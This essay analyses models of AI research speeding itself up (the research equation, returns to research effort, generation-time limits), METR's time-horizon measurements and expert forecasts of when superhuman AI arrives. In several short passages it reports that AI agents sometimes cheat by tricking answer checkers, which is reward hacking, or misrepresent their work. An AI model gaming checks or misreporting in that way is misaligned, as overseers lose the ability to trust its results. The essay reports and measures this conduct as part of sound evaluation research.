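Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think such debates pay too much attention to invention. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products people build with them, and the adoption of those products. Adoption can take decades because organisations have to change how they work. For example, factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The larger gains came after they redesigned their buildings and production lines around electricity, which took about forty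 years.

AI can make frequent headlines even when people use it little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are already out of date, but it is still useful to distinguish between trying a tool and reorganising work around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. Genewein and colleagues understate this position when they describe it as the view that AI's impact will be no larger than that of the internet or smartphones.

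The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is a good reason to doubt that AI would transform hospitals or courts within months of an invention. It is a weaker objection to an intelligence explosion, because an AI laboratory can use its own inventions immediately, without waiting for other institutions to accept them. Slow adoption would delay the loop of AI improving AI mainly if developers needed experience from real users to find out whether their systems had improved.

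### Four routes past human ability

Genewein and colleagues set a high bar for superintelligence. A system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The DeepMind researchers describe four routes there from a system of roughly median human ability:

- using more computing power, data and larger models
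- finding a fundamentally different method
- combining many systems into organisations or markets
- having AI improve AI

The first route relies on "effective compute", which counts more efficient software as if it were extra hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Multiplying these gives about elevenfold growth a year, which they round down to tenfold, and at that rate effective compute would increase ten-billion-fold in ten years.

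Spending can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year, since that would multiply it about 9,500 times in a decade. Genewein and colleagues also calculate that, without growth in spending, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years if the computing cost of a fixed task fell fourfold a year. Even if AI never became more capable, tasks that only the richest laboratories can now afford would become cheap.

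The third route resembles Hanson's picture more than Yudkowsky's. In it, many systems would specialise, trade with one another and become more capable together, much as a research institute can solve problems no member could solve alone. Only the fourth route requires the kind of loop Chalmers describes, so superintelligence could arrive without an intelligence explosion.

Genewein and colleagues do not predict which route will succeed or when. They say that weak forms of self-improvement are probably already under way, for example when AI helps write research code or produces training data for its successors. But there is no historical record of such a loop to forecast from, and they conclude that it might explode, fade out quickly or do anything in between.

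## Models and measurements of AI research that speeds itself up

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff calculated how quickly such a loop could run. Suppose AIs take over the work of improving computers when computing speed is doubling every two years. After the first doubling, the AIs run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year. The third takes six months and the fourth three months, so any number of doublings fits within four years. This is hyperbolic growth with p = 2.

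Solomonoff assumed that every doubling needs the same amount of research. If each doubling needs 14% more than the last, as the history of Moore's law suggests, each takes 57% as long as the one before, and the whole series takes about 4.7 years. This increase in difficulty therefore makes little difference. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) identifies larger obstacles, including the cost of each new generation of chips and the time needed to start producing it. Recent models mostly focus on software because a company can start using a better algorithm almost immediately.

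### The research equation

These models borrow an equation from the economics of growth:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A now stands for the quality of AI software. It is usually measured by efficiency, so A doubles when a new method does the same work with half the computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers help. Doubling their number doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. When both exponents equal 1, the research workforce has to double with every doubling of A to keep A growing at the same percentage rate.

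While people do the research, L grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. If AI systems do all of it, L equals CA, the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, because software that needs half as much computing lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, this is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β, so growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β.

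Most researchers write the same condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p, which is confusing because the two can differ, although they always lie on the same side of 1. With λ = 1.4 and β = 1, both r and p are 1.4. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is still 1.4 but p is 1.2, and A takes twice as long to reach infinity from the same starting growth rate.

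### An explosion in seventeen months

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues put numbers into this model in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Two other authors, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, had already argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, so the two papers are not independent.

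Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes both p and r about 1.39. They start from an estimate that better software currently halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability every 4.5 months. Once AI does all of the research, which has not happened yet, each doubling of A after the first would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

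Li and colleagues, who studied the same equation in October 2026, calculate that A becomes infinite after 16.65 months. That is slightly before the tenfold speed-up, which is possible only because the two groups define the 4.5-month doubling time differently. Li and colleagues use it to set the growth rate at the start. The rate begins rising at once, so the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. Chan and colleagues let the first doubling take the full 4.5 months, which makes A infinite after 19 months.

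Software has to become about 370 times as efficient for progress to become ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits must eventually push r below 1, but nobody knows when. If r fell below 1 after a hundredfold improvement in efficiency, progress would peak at about six times today's pace.

The estimated λ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, as Ord does, because people working at the same time get in each other's way. Large teams can benefit from specialisation, but the estimate may be high simply because researchers' computing power was growing too, and the model treats the resulting progress as an effect of adding researchers.

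If λ is actually 1 and β stays at 1.01, r is just below 1 and there is no explosion. However, it may be wrong to change λ alone, because when progress has been steady, only the ratio of λ to β, which is r, can be estimated from the record. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is 1, then β is 0.72, p is 1.28, and A becomes infinite after about 23 months. The case for an explosion therefore depends more on r than on λ.

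### Estimating the returns to research

The numbers come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay by Ho and Whitfill (2025) for Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language processing. They then compared this with estimates of how quickly software in each field had become more efficient. If doubling research effort doubles efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2.

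Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% credible interval (the range with a 90% chance of containing r if their model is right) lies entirely above 1 only for language models, where it runs from 1.07 to 3.21. For the other two fields, the intervals start at 0.73 and 0.38. Purely as an illustration, Li and colleagues turned the interval that starts at 0.73 into a probability distribution, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to infinity is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years, because the loop speeds up very slowly when r is only slightly above 1.

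Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. Modern language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe a lot to research on computer vision. A count of language papers leaves that research out. Much of the work at AI companies also never leads to a paper.

Ho and Whitfill therefore also looked at OpenAI. From 2022 to 2025, its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models in general improved about threefold. They give computing a weight of two thirds in research, based on how AI companies divide their spending. With that weighting, research inputs grew slightly faster than efficiency, giving an r of about 0.96. But this estimate leaves out the academic research OpenAI built on. Academic resources have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including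 them would raise r, perhaps back above 1.

Estimates of r could be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer design brings large gains only at large scale, so part of the apparent improvement in software may come from more computing power. Most estimates also leave out other gains, such as better training after a model's initial training run, and including them would raise r.

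Even a perfect estimate of r would describe a period in which research effort grew far more slowly than it would in an intelligence explosion. Economists developed the equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. Taken to its limit, it implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes, but real researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish. The equation also treats making AI more capable as equivalent to running more copies of it, and Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would achieve little. Ord is less concerned about this because he thinks the efficiency model may be a lower bound, since AI researchers could switch to making their successors more intelligent whenever that worked better.

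### When experiments need more computing

The equation leaves out the chips an AI laboratory needs to run experiments. If experiments account for two thirds of the research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, and the stock of chips is fixed, a growing AI workforce increases only the remaining third. They calculate that this cuts the effective r to a third, which lowers the central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.63. These values are below 1, so the loop fades out.

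This calculation assumes that labour can always partly replace computing, so that ten times as many researchers on the same chips raise the research input by about 2.2 times, however many there already are. If extra labour instead becomes less and less useful without more experiments, the speed of progress has a fixed limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* includes a standard formula of this type in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. That limit would rule out a mathematical singularity but still allow a year of progress in about twelve days.

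Researchers may be able to test ideas for large models only with large experiments. If experiments need computing in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that an intelligence explosion based on software alone is impossible, according to Chan and colleagues. More efficient software would not help by itself, because it would reduce the computing needed for a given experiment and increase the effective size of training runs at the same rate. They consider the question open, since researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and may get better at it.

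They list four frictions: diminishing returns, limits on computing and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a fixed amount of time. They think diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, though they base this on limited evidence, and they call the evidence on computing mixed. After 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. AI systems can generate their own training material where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, but this is harder in biology, where checking an answer may require an experiment.

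Chan and colleagues' treatment of hard-to-automate tasks relies on a wider economic model from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In this model, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Together, these two feedback loops can overcome diminishing returns even if neither could alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors produces a singularity within six years. This result holds despite tasks that AI can't yet do, as long as automation advances quickly enough. That condition is demanding, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult.

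Interconnects' sceptical essay *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding more agents and computing will bring more repetition and waste, so that progress looks more linear than exponential in hindsight. In the equation, λ would fall as the workforce grew. This is plausible because the potential workforce is enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) the chips can generate each day by the 500,000 that a model produces in a researcher's working day, and assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. They say the estimate could be ten times too high or too low, but nobody has experience of dividing a research programme among even two million researchers.

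Chan and colleagues conclude that the existing evidence is consistent with a software-driven explosion. I agree, but it is also consistent with a feedback loop that fades out.

### How long each round takes

Ord's objection applies even if r is far above 1. In the equation, improvement is continuous, so every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, someone has to train, test and start using each improved system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time.

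He proves that progress reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and A grows without limit over those rounds. For example, if every round takes at least a day, a year contains at most 366 rounds. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at the end of the year, however large the improvements are.

Shorter rounds lead to a singularity only if their total length is finite. If they last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit and there is no singularity. If the first lasts a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's model, infinitely many fit into two years. In that case A doesn't need to grow exponentially, because adding the same amount in every round is enough to reach infinity.

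Ord's theorem makes a mathematical singularity much less likely, since training and testing a new system probably takes some minimum time. Progress can still be super-exponential when rounds have a minimum length, but it can't reach infinity in finite time, whereas any growth faster than exponential does so in the continuous equation with a fixed p.

Li and colleagues find the same result when they add a delay to the research equation. If new software takes three months to reach the AI workforce, A never becomes infinite, but with r at 1.39, the number of times A has doubled would eventually double about every 6.4 months. Software that had improved a thousandfold would have improved a millionfold 6.4 months later, and a trillionfold 6.4 months after that. Physical limits would surely curb this growth, but the delay itself does little to prevent it.

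Ord expects a less extreme path, in which growth speeds up while AI shortens the generation time, settles into a fast exponential once that time can get no shorter, and finally levels off. He warns that even a large constant speed-up could be dangerous.

### Noticing the acceleration

Early measurements can't show whether growth will ever reach infinity. In Ord's example, a measure of AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure stays finite forever, even though its early growth looks hyperbolic.

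Li and colleagues ask the easier question of how soon an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements of a fixed size arrive at random, and they arrive more often as software gets better. Whether A reaches infinity still depends on whether r is above 1, but the randomness affects when it does. If every improvement doubles A, the central 90% of dates falls between 9.7 and 31.9 months after the start.

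The observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows both the original rate of progress and exactly how strong any acceleration would be. The observer decides once whether progress is accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The table shows the results for λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left before infinity |
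|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The observer notices while most of the time is still left if progress comes in many small improvements, but very late if it comes in large jumps. With doublings, the decision comes at about the point where Chan and colleagues expect progress to be ten times as fast as today.

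Real observers would do worse with the same record, because they don't know the original rate as precisely and can't easily tell what counts as an improvement. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by AI. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. But people inside a laboratory would have information that the model leaves out, such as how much faster their own work was going.

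### What the laboratories have measured

Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of the company's approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26% figure, so they are not an independent check.

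OpenAI measures how active its AI agents and researchers are. According to Li and colleagues, it reported in September 2026 that its agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked, and that its researchers were running more experiments and giving the agents harder tasks. OpenAI cautioned that part of the increase could be due to having more computing power than before, and that people still had to steer the work.

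None of these figures is an estimate of r or L. An agent can run for three days and produce nothing useful, and code is only one part of research. Even if AI did 26% of the work instantly and for free, and people spent the time they saved on the rest, output would rise by only about 35%. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration, which fits this calculation.

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that delegating work to AI is speeding up its AI development, but that recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. The company uses the term only for an AI system designing and developing its own successor without people, which excludes the weaker forms already under way.

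Tests of AI on research work have given mixed results. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that chose a research idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, though they note that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. They also report that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks, misrepresent their work or need human help to finish. OpenAI's model GPT-6 fails some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems that do well on benchmarks also don't always make people more productive in real work. The hardest part of research to automate may be judging what is worth doing and whether it has worked, and counting code does not measure that ability.

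*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) tries to connect such measurements to the models. It examines whether feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if the supply of human researchers and computing power for training stopped growing. The paper breaks the loop into separate effects and estimates the strength of each. Two of its nine authors summarise the work in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The most uncertain effect, on which the whole loop depends, is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

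The note for METR describes its numerical estimates as "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. Chan and colleagues conclude from the paper that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but they think newer systems are probably getting close. A better estimate would require knowing how much AI companies spend on staff, on computing for experiments and on computing to run AI researchers. The companies have these figures but have not fully published them.

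## Dating superhuman AI from capability trends and expert opinion

Forecasters can't yet calculate when AI research will speed itself up, because the numbers they need are uncertain or secret. So most estimate when superhuman AI will arrive by extending a trend in what AI systems can do, or by asking experts. These methods have largely replaced the hardware curves that Moravec and Kurzweil used.

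The last major forecast of the older kind was Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020, written for Open Philanthropy. Kurzweil had estimated how much computing a brain does, whereas Cotra estimated how much it would take to train a machine with comparable abilities. Her estimates, or anchors, came from several comparisons with biology. They ranged from roughly 10^24 operations, the number a human brain performs while growing up, to roughly 10^41, the number performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She weighted the anchors, then projected chip prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when somebody could afford the training. Her median for AI as transformative as the industrial revolution was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Because the anchors span seventeen orders of magnitude, the date depended heavily on the weights. Once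 language models could do useful work, forecasters could measure their abilities directly.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers had noticed that AI agents struggled more to string many steps together than to carry out single steps (METR, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025).

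METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answer to each. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to do the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives less weight to a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which in simplified form is

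P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work on its own, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Nor does an agent have a 50% chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original task suite. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

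The series now runs from seconds to days. Most of the figures below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the later ones come from METR's updates.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
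| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

METR has revised its method. It first estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, then raised this to 5 hours 20 minutes when it enlarged the task suite in January 2026. In March it corrected a statistical error that had inflated some recent estimates by up to a fifth.

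The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. A post on the January update, *METR Time Horizons*, put the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing on reinforcement learning and could no longer raise it quickly.

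METR's latest reading, from 20 November 2026, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the doubling time is still about 3.6 months. The expected slowdown has therefore not shown up yet.

### From a horizon to a date

To extrapolate, a forecaster chooses a target length and counts the doublings needed to reach it. A common target is a working month, or 167 hours. Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would have to grow about 31-fold to reach it, which takes almost exactly five doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the target is reached after 20 months, in July 2027. If each takes seven months, it is reached after nearly three years, in October 2028.

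The table adds two other starting points. One is Opus 4.5's horizon at 80% success, which was only 27 minutes according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The other is GPT-6 Astra's horizon, counting a working week as 40 hours.

| Starting point | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 50% success | July 2027 | October 2028 |
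| Opus 4.5, 80% success | September 2028 | November 2030 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 50% success | May 2027 | November 2027 |

All of these dates are for month-long software tasks with answers that a program can check. A system could complete such tasks and still fall well short of superhuman AI.

The extrapolation also assumes that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown, but as with computing prices, the trend could still reach a limit later.

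### Problems with the measurements

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and by early 2026 it was running out of hard enough tasks. Lee reports that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." From May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks.

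A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the graph does not address reliability, the main weakness of generative AI. If the 50% and 80% horizons of Opus 4.5 are right, the fitted curve implies a 95% horizon of about two minutes, though this is an extrapolation because METR has too few very short tasks to measure high reliability well. METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so requiring more reliability would delay the dates without changing the trend.

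Another uncertainty is that agents sometimes cheat by tricking the program that checks their answers, which METR calls reward hacking. METR searches the runs for signs of it, and human reviewers decide how to score them. Suppose an agent passes 60% of its day-long tasks but cheated in a quarter of those passes. The horizon is longer than a day if METR counts those runs as successes, but shorter if it counts them as failures, because the success rate drops to 45%. Neither choice is obviously right, because a run in which the agent cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly.

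METR's estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain too. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much timing errors matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too, and the doubling time stays the same.

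If the time horizon doubles every four months, a 2.3-fold error therefore shifts the date of a month-long horizon by only about five months. Witkin's objection weakens claims about what a model can do today more than it weakens the trend. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If it did, the estimated doubling time could also be biased.

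### Checkable tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and neither the agents nor the human testers know much about the background. Someone who already knows a project can often do the same work much faster. The tasks rarely involve other people, unclear goals or serious consequences for mistakes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 46% of tasks in its own research work that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50% horizon on this work is therefore probably around two or three hours. METR's 50% horizon for GPT-6 Astra is more than ten times as long.

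In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares AI's time horizons on real work with estimates based on METR's results, using the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. He puts this horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while the METR-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a given horizon by five doublings, or about 20 months if horizons double every four months. But Naam says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts, in which case the delay would keep getting longer.

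OpenAI's figures are more encouraging at lower success rates. In March, its agents completed 23% of tasks that take two to four hours. By October, they completed 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. The length of task they could complete 23% of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend, though the comparison is rough. The Russian site iXBT notes in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI warned researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

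METR's November update also included tests of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such work is hard to check, so it is also hard to train models to do it.

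### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, and doesn't need human timings. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale so that GPT-5 scores 150. Thirteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

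According to iXBT, Epoch estimates that progress on its index has averaged 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that rate, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4. This agrees well with METR's trend but doesn't independently confirm it, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

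The same AI progress looks like a straight line on Epoch's scale and an exponential on METR's. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that neither scale settles which description is right, because no measure of AI ability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement. A forecaster can still predict when a score will reach a certain value, but has to argue separately for what that score means in practice.

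A change in slope on one scale still suggests that something about the process has changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, but had too little data there to rule one out. Epoch therefore cautions that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

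METR also studied Anthropic's unpublished data and concluded in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's version of the index showed 1.9 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the gain to higher spending and other inputs.

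If the pace has really doubled and the change lasts, extrapolating with a constant doubling time will give dates that are too late. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the report led many people to shorten their forecasts.

### How the AI 2027 forecasters get their dates

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and was not a best guess they all shared. Lifland says they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be, given that any story becomes less likely with each added detail.

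In one of their original methods, the authors chose a time horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder, extended METR's trend to reach it, and added time for the difference between test problems and real work. They also gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the last.

The effect of that assumption is small at first and grows with each doubling. Starting with Opus 4.5 and a first doubling of four months, five doublings take about 16 months instead of 20. Ten doublings, which lead to a horizon of 2.7 working years, take 26 months instead of 40. The horizon becomes infinite at 40 months, so any target, however long, is reached before then. This is hyperbolic growth with a p of about 1.15. The forecasters can argue that an agent able to handle a year-long project needs few new skills for a two-year one, but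 METR's early data did not favour a hyperbola.

Their newer model uses the horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute (hardware and software gains combined) a given level of coding ability requires, then simulates how AI speeds up research on the way to that level. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

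AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again. A shift of about a year and a half within three months shows how sensitive the model is to new evidence. The Automated Coder comes before superhuman AI, which would also need research judgement and ability in many other fields.

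### Asking the experts

Expert surveys don't require choosing a benchmark, but their results depend on who responds and how the questions are worded. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2014) reports a survey of four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in conferences on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. The response rate was 65% among participants in the general AI conferences, but only 29% among the most cited authors and 10% in the Greek association.

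Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of this was 2040. It was also 2040 among participants in conferences on general AI, but 2050 among the most cited AI authors. The conference participants supplied 72 of the 170 replies, so people already interested in general AI strongly influenced the combined result.

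AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed a much larger and more ordinary group of researchers. Its third survey, described in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), used nearly the same questions as those of 2016 and 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. About 15% of those invited took part, and most groups responded at similar rates. AI Impacts averaged the respondents' probabilities for each year, and its headline date is the year when that average reaches 50%.

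In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that this had happened. The panel's dates assume that it does happen by then, and the experts' median date was 2050. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of it happening by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, so their unconditional median date would be later than 2050.

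Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, combines the predictions of more than 1,800 people. To count as "weakly general" AI under its criteria, a single system must pass a Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn an old video game. To count as the first general AI system, it must also pass a harder Turing test, write programs and assemble a model car.

The table compares these forecasts with the Automated Coder median and with a survey of predictions about AI's progress in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the survey was open to anyone interested.

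| Source and date | Milestone | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, at a typical person's level | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2116 |
| AI Futures open survey, 2025 | Every cognitive task, better than people | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, if before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
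| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |

### Why the answers differ by decades

The two dates from AI Impacts can't both be right. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation of occupations should be possible by 2047, but the survey's date for it is 69 years later. AI Impacts assigned the two questions to different respondents at random, so differences between the groups probably don't explain the gap.

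The questions probably made people think about different things. Those asked about occupations began with particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and may have pictured practical obstacles that "every task" doesn't bring to mind. In AI Impacts' surveys, people also gave later dates when asked how likely something was within a certain number of years than when asked which year had a certain probability. A single median from such a survey is of little use for dating superhuman AI without the exact question.

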